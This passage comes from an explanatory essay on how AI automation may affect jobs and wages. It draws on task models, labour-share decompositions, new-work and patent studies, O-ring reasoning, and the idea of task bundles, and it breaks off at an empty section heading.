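AI may raise productivity in many services as well, so it is not obvious which industry would be like the string quartet. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector: goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft work. A machine might be able to do this work, but the buyer would not get the same product.

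The strongest evidence for Imas's argument is how spending changes with income. He cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of the historical movement between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022, the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for the kinds of spending Imas has in mind, such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

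In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, Imas also found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In a later experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a print by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. This suggests that AI makes a work feel less exclusive. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will pay a human nurse or waiter when a good machine costs a tenth as much, and a taste for one-of-a-kind objects does not obviously create millions of jobs.

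Coffee shops are a more ordinary example. Klein points out in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that many people now have espresso machines at home, yet there are more baristas than ever. Imas adds that Starbucks tried running its stores with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and is hiring more baristas per store. But customers also pay for a seat and a place to meet, so the barista may not be the main attraction.

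The economist Philip Trammell makes what is probably the most serious objection in a comment on the essay. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to the continual invention of new things to buy. Comparing rich and poor households today cannot show this effect, because both choose from the same products. Advanced AI would probably speed up the invention of new products, and many of them would not need a human.

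Baumol's list of shrinking trades is also a problem for Imas, who names bespoke tailors among the jobs that will last. Imas replies that craftsmen lost business when most households could barely afford the basics and bought the cheaper machine-made version. He thinks people will spend more on the human element once the basics cost very little. That is possible, but households in rich countries have had cheap shirts for decades, and very few of them buy tailor-made clothes.

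Imas's case is stronger for care and teaching, which already employ many people. Even there, we cannot infer from today's jobs how much buyers value a human, because until recently they had no machine to choose instead. The economist Pascual Restrepo is also doubtful about relying on the "human touch". Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and accepts that labour's share of income may fall. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

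### When the spending does not arrive

At the end of the two-industry example, people spend 10,000 dollars a week, of which 6,000 comes from the wages of the 60 workers who moved. While those workers are unemployed, the only wages are the 4,000 dollars earned by the 40 people who still have jobs. If they spend 800 on goods and 3,200 on services, they support 8 jobs in goods and 32 in services, or 40 in total. The economy can get stuck there because firms have no reason to hire the 60 unemployed workers without more sales, and those sales depend on the 60 having wages to spend.

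For employment to recover, somebody has to spend more than they currently earn. The unemployed can use their savings, firms can borrow to expand, and the central bank can encourage borrowing by cutting interest rates. The government can also borrow to pay benefits. If it paid each of the 60 workers 50 dollars a week and they spent it all, the extra 3,000 dollars a week would support 30 more jobs.

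The shortfall may be worse if income moves from workers to wealthy owners, who tend to spend a smaller part of it. In February 2026, Citrini Research alarmed investors with a scenario in which mass layoffs of office workers could cause spending to collapse in this way. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) disputes the scenario because new technology has historically raised total output and cheaper goods raise real incomes. It also cites the pandemic, when governments injected more than 6 percent of GDP and employment recovered quickly. But according to the commentary, governments might not act in time again. After the inflation that began in 2022, central banks were keeping interest rates high, and governments with large deficits were reluctant to borrow more.

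Klein suggests that 8 million displaced workers might be harder to deal with than 80 million, because only the larger number would force governments to act. By the best estimates, the United States lost around 2 million jobs to competition from China, and the places that lost them got very little help. More spending across the whole economy would not have been enough for those places if the new jobs were far away or needed other skills.

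American farmers were stuck in a similar way in the 1930s. The Depression had causes other than the tractor, but it made it harder for farmers to leave for other work. Farm incomes were very low and, as Dimitri and colleagues note, there were few jobs off the farm. Agriculture's share of the workforce fell by about 0.65 percentage points a year between 1900 and 1930, but by less than 0.4 points a year between 1930 and 1945, even with the wartime boom at the end. Over those same 15 years, the number of tractors still rose from 920,000 to 2.4 million.

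## How automation removes tasks and new tasks appear

Most machines take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest, so counting jobs by industry misses part of what happens to workers. For example, it does not explain why Autor and Salomons found that when industries became more productive, employment recovered but the labour share did not. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) offer an explanation based on tasks instead of industries.

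### A line of tasks with a moving boundary

Making and selling a shirt involves tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and transport, each done by people or machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange all tasks along a line, with those that suit people best at the top. The line runs from *N* − 1 to *N*, so its length is always 1. Machines can do every task up to a boundary, *I*, and only people can do the tasks above it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines cost less than people wherever they can do the work, so firms use machines for all tasks up to *I*.

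Automation moves *I* up. New tasks, such as computerised design in the textile industry, appear at the top of the line and raise *N*, and the oldest tasks drop off the bottom.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at 0.4, so people do 60 percent of the tasks. If machines improve and the boundary moves to 0.5, people do only 50 percent. If new tasks then shift the line so that it runs from 0.1 to 1.1, people again do 60 percent.

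Total output, *Y*, is then

*Y = Π × [Γ^(1/σ) × (A_L × L)^ρ + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) × (A_K × K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*L* is the amount of labour and *K* the amount of capital, meaning machines and software. *A_L* and *A_K* measure how productive labour and capital are in the tasks they do. *Γ* (gamma) is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for differences in productivity between tasks. It falls when *I* rises and grows when *N* rises. *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. *Π* (capital pi) is the productivity gain from giving each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply, and *ρ* (rho) is shorthand for (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

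Economists used a similar formula long before the task model, but they kept *Γ* fixed, so technology could only make people or machines better at what they already did. In the task model, a welding robot lowers *Γ* because it takes over work that people used to do.

The labour share follows from the same symbols and two prices, the wage *W* and the cost of renting a machine, *R*:

*labour share = 1 / (1 + [(1 − Γ)/Γ] × [(R/A_K)/(W/A_L)]^(1 − σ))*

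*W/A_L* is the cost of a unit of work done by a person, and *R/A_K* is the cost of the same unit done by a machine. If *σ* is 1, the labour share doesn't depend on these costs. It equals *Γ*, which is then *N* − *I*, so if people do 60 percent of the tasks, they earn 60 percent of the income.

Costs matter only a little for other values of *σ*. Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8 for *σ*. Suppose *Γ* is 0.6 and a unit of work costs the same whether a person or a machine does it, so the labour share is 60 percent. If human work became twice as expensive relative to machine work, the share would rise only to about 63 percent. So in this model, a large fall in the labour share usually means that machines have taken over tasks.

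### Three effects on total pay

The wage bill, which is everything employers pay for labour, equals the labour share times output. If an economy produces 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, workers earn 60. If the share then falls to 50 percent, total pay rises only if output grows by more than 20 percent, to above 120.

In the model, automation always lowers an industry's labour share because firms need fewer people for the tasks that machines have taken over. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more work in the tasks that people still do. Total pay can rise or fall, depending on whether this productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

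New tasks for people also raise output. They increase the labour share too, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Since both effects are positive, new tasks always raise total pay.

How much output grows after automation depends on how much money the machines save. In the table below, a tenth of all tasks moves from people to machines and the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that *σ* is 1, that the numbers of workers and machines are fixed, and that each worker or machine is equally productive in every task it can do.

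| Cost of human work before the change, compared with machine work | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | +5% | −12% |
| 5 times as high | +15% | −4% |
| 10 times as high | +23% | +3% |

Workers lose most in the top row, where the machines save the least. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" because they are good enough to replace people but save too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere. One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human staff even though most people consider it worse. A far better machine would displace just as many people from these tasks but make the economy much richer.

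The savings also depend on the wage. Replacing a well-paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one, so the same machine can raise total pay where labour is scarce and lower it where labour is plentiful. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than for those in the United States.

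### Average pay and the pay of the displaced

The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the number of machines is fixed. When machines take over more tasks, firms spread the same machines over more work, and the cost of using them rises. Their owners then collect much of the gain. In the long run, however, firms can build more machines.

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) assumes that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. Under this assumption, automation raises the average wage whenever it saves money. Competition keeps the price of a product equal to its cost, so when a machine makes production cheaper and the price of machines doesn't rise, firms bid for workers until wages have absorbed the saving. If human work in the table's top row costs twice as much as machine work, total pay under this assumption rises by 15 percent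 instead of falling by 12. The labour share still drops to 50 percent, but output grows by 38 percent.

Supply is probably closer to fixed in the first years after an invention and closer to unlimited after a few decades. The optimistic result also requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

Even when the average wage rises, the people whose tasks disappear may lose. The 2025 model divides workers into groups with different skills. As long as each group keeps to its own kind of task, a small change in technology has this effect:

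*change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost)*

Suppose clerks earn a tenth of national income and other workers earn half of it. Software takes over a tenth of the clerks' tasks at about two thirds of the cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *λ* (lambda), is 0.5. In the model, output then grows by about 2 percent. Other workers' wages rise by 4 percent and the clerks' wages fall by 16 percent. The average wage, weighted by each group's earnings, rises by 0.7 percent.

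In practice, the clerks would look for other work. They might apply for jobs in shops, which would limit their losses but push down the pay of shop workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call these "ripple effects", and they can affect people whose own tasks have not been automated.

One study divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours of work per person by about 8 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and its hours by 26 percent. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 percent of the change in wage differences between the groups.

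If automation also raised everyone's wages by 10 percent, these comparisons between groups would not show it, so a relative fall of 12 percent could mean a small or a large loss in real terms.

A better tool for an old task does not help workers in the way a new task does. When a lighter hammer lets carpenters do more work, the price of carpentry falls, and their wages may fall too. Fertilizer can similarly reduce the number of farm jobs.

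### The United States before and after 1987

Nobody records how many tasks machines take over each year, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the shift from changes in the labour share of each American industry. They first calculated how much of each change wages and machine prices could explain, using the value of 0.8 for *σ*, and attributed the rest to changes in how tasks were divided between people and machines. For example, if an industry's labour share fell by 5 percent, and wages and machine prices explained a fall of 1 percent, they attributed the remaining 4 percent to tasks.

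They then had to separate displacement from reinstatement. They assumed that an industry does not automate and create new tasks at the same time. Where the unexplained change was negative, averaged over five years, they counted it as displacement, and where it was positive they counted it as reinstatement. Adding up the industries gave these annual rates:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
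| Growth in total pay per head of population | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

Movement between industries and changes in relative prices explain the small remainder.

In the four decades after the Second World War, machines took over many tasks, but new tasks made up for almost all of the lost demand for labour. After 1987, automation removed demand for labour faster, and new tasks added it more slowly. The gap between the two was 0.35 percent a year, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent over the period after 1987. In manufacturing, automation alone reduced it by about 1.1 percent a year. Total pay per head hardly grew after 2000.

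Slower output growth contributed more to the slowdown than displacement did. Annual growth in total pay fell by 1.17 percentage points. Slower output growth accounts for 0.86 of this, and the worse balance between lost and new tasks for 0.34. The two causes may overlap, because fewer new tasks also means slower output growth. So-so automation would also help explain why productivity growth was so disappointing even as machines took over more work.

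The method is weakest in treating everything left unexplained as a change in tasks. If a company moves assembly work abroad, its industry's labour share falls, and the method counts the fall as displacement. The same can happen if firms gain the power to charge higher prices or pay lower wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their results against more direct evidence. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs shifted away from labour, and industries with more new job titles shifted towards it. Both patterns held when they accounted for offshoring and Chinese imports. They did not determine how much market power contributed. The rates in the table may also be too low, because when an industry automates some tasks and adds others within the same five years, the calculation counts only the difference.

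An earlier wave of automation turned out better for labour. Between about 1850 and 1870, while American farmers were buying horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent. But manufacturing was growing, and workers received a larger share of income there than in farming. That share also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take as a sign that many new tasks were appearing in factories and offices. They find no comparably strong effect from new tasks after 1987.

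### Jobs that had no name in 1940

The decomposition does not measure new tasks directly. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looks for them in the index of about 30,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their work. When staff keep coming across a job that fits no existing title, managers can add a new one. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the census that they were bicycle merchants in 1900 and inventors of aeroplanes in 1910. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

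Autor and colleagues compared editions of the index and estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent in the professions and 46 percent in production jobs. A new title does not always mean a new activity. People cared for fingernails long before "fingernail technician" was added in 2000, but by then enough of them did it for a living to warrant a title.

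The 60 percent figure is probably too high. The census does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if 30 percent of an occupation's titles were new, 30 percent of its workers held them. Two years later, the same four economists checked this assumption against what workers had written on confidential survey forms. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles new since 1970, whereas the assumption gives about a third. The assumption may be less misleading over the longer period since 1940, because it is least accurate for the newest titles, which few people hold yet. The direct count is also cautious, because the economists required a closer match before accepting a title as new.

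In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also examined which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of every US utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the occupation's tasks, as listed in a government dictionary. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles in the census, which suggest what the occupation produces, because such a patent might improve or extend what the workers offer. Software converted each text into numbers that represent the meanings of its words, so that related texts could match even if they used different words. The team kept the closest 15 percent of matches.

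For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers. Similar wording is rough evidence, since it cannot show that a patent replaced or helped anyone. Many occupations also have large numbers of both kinds of patent.

New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation patents, but automation patents made no clear difference once the study accounted for augmentation.

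This could be misleading if growing demand for an occupation's work both attracts inventors and creates new specialities. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble many later ones. The timing of a breakthrough is hard to predict, and it leads to more patents in its field about two decades later, so those later patents are less likely to be a response to current demand.

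Using only this source of variation, the study estimated that 10 percent more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while 10 percent more automation patents lowered it by about 0.42 percent. Because the study compares occupations within the same industries, it is evidence that innovation affects which occupations grow, but it cannot show whether the economy as a whole gained or lost jobs.

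The balance also seems to have worsened over time. These are the effects on employment per decade of 10 percent more patents of each kind:

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation patents | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation patents | −0.28% | −0.51% |

This fits what Acemoglu and Restrepo found with entirely different data. But the early estimate for automation is so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero or as large as the later estimate. The study's simpler correlations show a clearer increase, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new for a firm conclusion.

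Between 1940 and 1980, many new jobs were in factories and offices and paid mid-range wages. Since 1980, most have been in well-paid professions or, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. A machinist who lost work to a machine in the 1990s could not easily become a software developer, and a new job in personal care would often have paid less than the old one.

### Why new work pays more

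Autor and colleagues (2026) argue that expertise earns a high wage if it is necessary and scarce. The expertise needed for a new kind of job often meets both conditions, since somebody needs the work done and few people know how to do it yet.

From 2011 to 2023, people in new work earned about 17 percent more than other workers, mostly because new work is more common in well-paid occupations. Among people with similar backgrounds in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 1.8 percent. It was 3.8 percent for new work connected to technology, such as managing databases, and 1.0 percent for other new work, such as planning conferences.

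Job titles added between 2000 and 2018 carried a wage premium of about 4.7 percent, compared with about 1.6 percent for those added from 1980 to 2000 and none for those from the 1970s. Most likely, the premium fades as more people learn the job. The same pattern appears for both technological and other new work, which makes it less plausible that recent jobs were better from the start. The data do not show how much of the fading comes from more people having the skill and how much from employers needing it less.

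New jobs may also attract people who would have earned more anyway. To test this, Autor and colleagues linked individual census records from 1940 and 1950. People who held new work in 1940 earned slightly more in 1950, even compared with people who had earned the same in 1940. This suggests that they had learned something valuable, though it cannot rule out hidden differences in ability.

New work pays a premium of a few percent that disappears within a few decades, which does little to compensate people for losing an old trade. Those who earn the premium are disproportionately young and well educated, and workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely to hold new jobs. New work can keep supporting wages in general only if new specialities keep appearing.

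Some new tasks appear because of demand rather than an invention. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of job was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar counties without such a factory, although the shares had not differed in 1940. The 2024 study found that Chinese imports had the opposite effect after 1990, when the occupations that faced the most competition gained fewer new job titles.

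### Could machines take the new tasks too?

New tasks raise the labour share only if people do them, and the task models largely assume that people will. Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which people have the advantage, and mention only in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better. The 2025 model assumes that every group of workers has some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do. Acemoglu and colleagues write that this assumption "rules out the possibility that capital will perform all tasks". The models are useful for working out what happens if new tasks for people keep appearing, but they give no reason to believe that this will always happen.

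The census index has a similar gap, because a title enters it only after enough people have written that title on a form. If machines did a new task from the start, nobody would list that task as an occupation. The index can therefore show that much new human work appeared, but not what share of all new tasks went to people. It also keeps the titles of jobs that no longer exist, so it cannot show how long new work usually lasts.

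How long people keep a new task matters as much as how quickly new tasks appear. In the simple case, the labour share equals *N* − *I* and machines take over tasks in the order in which they appeared. If new tasks make up 2 percent of all tasks each year and people keep each one for 30 years, people do 60 percent of all tasks. If machines can do a new task after 10 years, the human share eventually falls to 20 percent. New tasks would have to appear three times as fast to keep it at 60 percent.

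AI may shorten this period because it can learn from the people doing the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which every task produces data, such as recordings of calls or a law firm's old cases, and firms use the data to train AI, so labour "trains its own replacement". The paper cites companies that are building mock offices, with an email inbox and a web browser, where AI systems can practise whole white-collar jobs.

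In this model, data from one task can also help machines do another. If a chain of such links connects all tasks, machines eventually do nearly everything, but the last tasks take a very long time to automate because people remain cheaper than machines for them. The model has a fixed range of tasks, so it leaves out the race between automation and new work. A completely new task would start without any data of its own, which should give people a head start, though a short one if the task resembled others that AI had already learned.

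The strongest historical evidence on the other side is that people have kept finding new work through eight decades of automation, including the spread of computers. The labour share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, whereas automation alone should have lowered it steadily. However, most earlier machines did a narrow range of tasks, as Amodei points out. The balance between lost and new tasks also worsened after 1987, long before AI could write software or answer legal questions. The decomposition ends in 2017 and the census index was last updated in 2018, so neither can show how long people keep a new task once AI can learn it from them.

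## Why automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable

Workers can gain from automation even when no new tasks appear, because the tasks they keep may become more valuable. The usual example is radiology, the medical specialty that uses scans to diagnose disease. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, distinguishes this prediction about technology from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside Hinton's field.

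The prediction has held up better than the advice. By 2017 an AI model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. US regulators have approved 1,357 medical devices with AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Yet Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the average higher, at $571,000.

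Part of the explanation has little to do with AI. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists were already in short supply. Doctors also order more scans when results come back sooner. Within a year of Vancouver General Hospital replacing film with digital images, its radiologists were 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. In the United States, where hospitals were making the same change, scans per insured patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

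The law also protects radiologists. For most AI tools, US regulators require a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the report, and many insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that this makes radiology a poor guide to other occupations, because patients aren't allowed to replace the radiologist with AI even if they want to. One investigation also estimated in 2024 that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Radiologists' high pay is therefore weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the reading.

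Reading scans is also only one of a radiologist's tasks. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the total time includes meals, and that many radiologists do no teaching or surgery-like procedures, so a typical radiologist may well spend most of the day on images. Either way, a hospital that automates the reading still needs somebody for the other tasks, which may become more or less valuable.

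### Tasks that multiply

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory* uses that failure as a model for work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. In such work, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product requires ten tasks and each goes right 95 percent of the time, the product works only 60 percent of the time. If each goes right 99 percent of the time, it works 90 percent of the time. So a worker who is about 4 percent better at every task produces 51 percent more working products.

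Good work is also worth more when the other tasks go well. Suppose you raise your success rate from 80 to 90 percent. In every hundred products, 6 more will work if everything else goes right 60 percent of the time, and 9 more will work if everything else goes right 90 percent of the time. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. In a 2015 passage reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied the same reasoning to machines. When machines make some steps more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

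Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A job has *n* tasks, and the worker has *h* hours to divide among them. The quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* measures the worker's productivity. Without machines, the worker does best by spending equal time on every task, so output is

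*(a × h/n)^n*

If machines of quality *θ* (theta) take over *k* tasks, the worker spends the same hours on the remaining *n − k*, and output becomes

*θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)*

Output always rises if the machines are at least as good as the worker was, and it can rise even if they are much worse. Suppose a machine takes over one of ten tasks and does it only 40 percent as well. The worker can then spend 11 percent more time on each of the other nine tasks, and because these gains multiply, output rises by about 3 percent.

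This is hard to believe of most real jobs because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a contract doesn't usually write one that is twice as good. Automation also has to save time in the first place. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of the software's findings are real.

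### Three tasks and three hours

Better machines can first raise the value of a person's work and then eliminate it, as a small example shows. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities. Without a machine, the worker spends an hour on each task and produces 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose free machines can do any of the tasks with quality *m*. If they do two tasks, the person can spend all three hours on the last one, and output is 3*m*². If they do all three, output is *m*³, so the person adds 3*m*² − *m*³.

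| Machine quality (*m*) | Output with the person | Output of machines alone | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 15.625 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The last column shows the most a firm would pay to keep this person. The actual wage could be lower if many other people can do the job. At *m* = 1, a machine does each task as well as the person did when working alone, but the person is worth twice as much to the firm as before. A machine has to be three times as good to replace somebody who can spend the whole day on one task. Past *m* = 2, the person's contribution falls quickly, while output keeps rising.

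Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the same pattern in Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*. He expects people with simple tasks to become more productive and richer "until their work is worth nothing". So rising pay in a job that uses AI is not good evidence that the job is safe.

If machines cost money, the firm may automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine costs as much as 4 units of output. At *m* = 2, one machine would raise output from 1 to 4.5, a gain of 3.5, which is less than its cost. Two machines would raise output to 12, a gain of 11 for a cost of 8. As machines slowly improve, the firm buys none until their quality reaches about 1.7, and then it buys two. Gans and Goldfarb also find in their model that steady technical progress can lead to sudden changes at work.

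The last task in a job is often the most profitable to automate, because only then can the firm stop paying the worker. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks for a living than about management consultants. A consultant has perhaps seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, including data analysis and dealing with clients. A long-haul driver mostly drives, and other people usually do the loading. A company could save the driver's entire wage by automating driving, so it has good reason to invest heavily in that automation.

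### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

In the O-ring example, all the tasks are equally hard. In real jobs, automation can also change how many people are able to do the work that remains. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks, who keep a firm's books, with inventory clerks, who keep track of its stock. Computers took over many routine tasks in both jobs, but the results were very different:

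| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Automation mostly removed the easier tasks from accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping. The problem-solving that remained takes training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could earn more. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anybody can do those tasks, so many more people took the job and pay fell.

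Autor and Thompson assume in their model that experts can do simple tasks but non-experts cannot do expert ones, and that each worker must do every task in a job that machines don't do. When machines take over a job's easier tasks, its experts become more productive and their pay rises. If machines take over the hardest task instead, anybody can do the rest, so new workers enter and the wage falls. The new workers gain and the former experts lose. Automation in this model always raises output but never makes everyone better off.

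To test the model, Autor and Thompson rated the difficulty of thousands of tasks by their vocabulary, because experts use words that other people rarely need. "Makes beds" gets a very low score, while a task that involves punchcard tabulating machines gets a high one. They then compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. Wages rose, relative to other occupations, in jobs that had lost easy tasks or gained hard ones. Employment tended to fall where the work had come to require more expertise and to rise where it required less. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

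Taxi driving became easier once drivers no longer had to know the streets. The number of drivers roughly tripled between 2000 and 2018, and their wages fell by 5 percent relative to other workers, according to lecture slides by Autor and Thompson. The number of proofreaders fell by 43 percent over the same years, and those who remained earned relatively more.

Demand could explain some of this too. Ride-hailing apps attracted new passengers as well as new drivers. Firms may also have needed fewer accounting clerks because they already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand for every occupation's work is elastic.

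Higher pay in an occupation also doesn't mean that the people who used to do it earn more. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how good workers are at different tasks and use a model to project what happens when AI language models automate some of those tasks. In their projection, average pay rises in the office jobs that AI affects most, but largely because different people end up doing them. Workers who were best at processing information leave for other work and earn less, while those who are better with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who could not do these jobs well before and now switch into them.

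### Why some tasks stay together

People may give AI a task that they do better themselves if AI also does the tasks around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the results. If AI does only one of these steps, the data scientist has to check that step, but if AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts the report in one go, the data scientist checks only the report.

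For example, suppose a data scientist takes 15 minutes to find the data, and checking AI work takes 20 minutes, however many steps it covers. Using AI only to find the data would waste time. But suppose AI already does the analysis and the report, and gets them right 80 percent of the time. If the data scientist has AI try again after each failure, checking takes 25 minutes on average. If AI also finds the data, and gets that right 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 72 percent of the time and checking takes about 28 minutes. The data scientist avoids 15 minutes of work by spending about 3 more minutes on checking. If AI found the right data only half the time, checking would take 50 minutes on average, and it would be faster to find the data by hand.

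Long chains are easier to build when the tasks that suit AI come one after another. A lecturer can have AI do the background reading, examples and slides together, but a tutor does similar work in small pieces between a student's questions. Demirer and colleagues find that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps, and that AI does less of the work in occupations where the suitable steps are scattered. AI is also more likely to do a step in occupations where it does the steps next to it. These patterns fit the theory, though the evidence is indirect. A language model worked out the order of the steps in each occupation, and the data on AI use come from one company, Anthropic.

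Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the work. If it is easy, the job is a "weak bundle", and AI does the task while the person is left with a narrower job. In a "strong bundle", the task is hard to separate, so AI helps but the person still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

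In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives several reasons why tasks may be hard to separate. Customers' needs can be unpredictable. A Chinese customer service company that has used its own AI model for two years still employs people, because a routine call can turn into a delicate one and constant switching between AI and staff would cost too much. Doing one task can also make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. When several contributors produce something together, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person responsible for all of it.

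Garicano uses this to explain why a well-known 2013 forecast for accountants looks wrong. The forecast gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of being automated, but the United States has 1.6 million of them, and the government expects that number to grow 5 percent by 2034. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and takes the legal risk. Bookkeeping clerks' tasks are easier to separate from one another, and the government expects the number of clerks to fall by 6 percent.

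A strong bundle protects workers only while AI can't do every task in it. If switching between AI and staff is expensive, a company whose AI can handle delicate calls as well as routine ones has a good reason to give it every call. Legal responsibility may protect workers for longer, because it depends on courts and insurers as well as on what AI can do. Bundles can also weaken. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls unbundling the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheap, AI can take over more of the separate tasks, and many more people can compete for the rest.

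### The last 10 percent of a job

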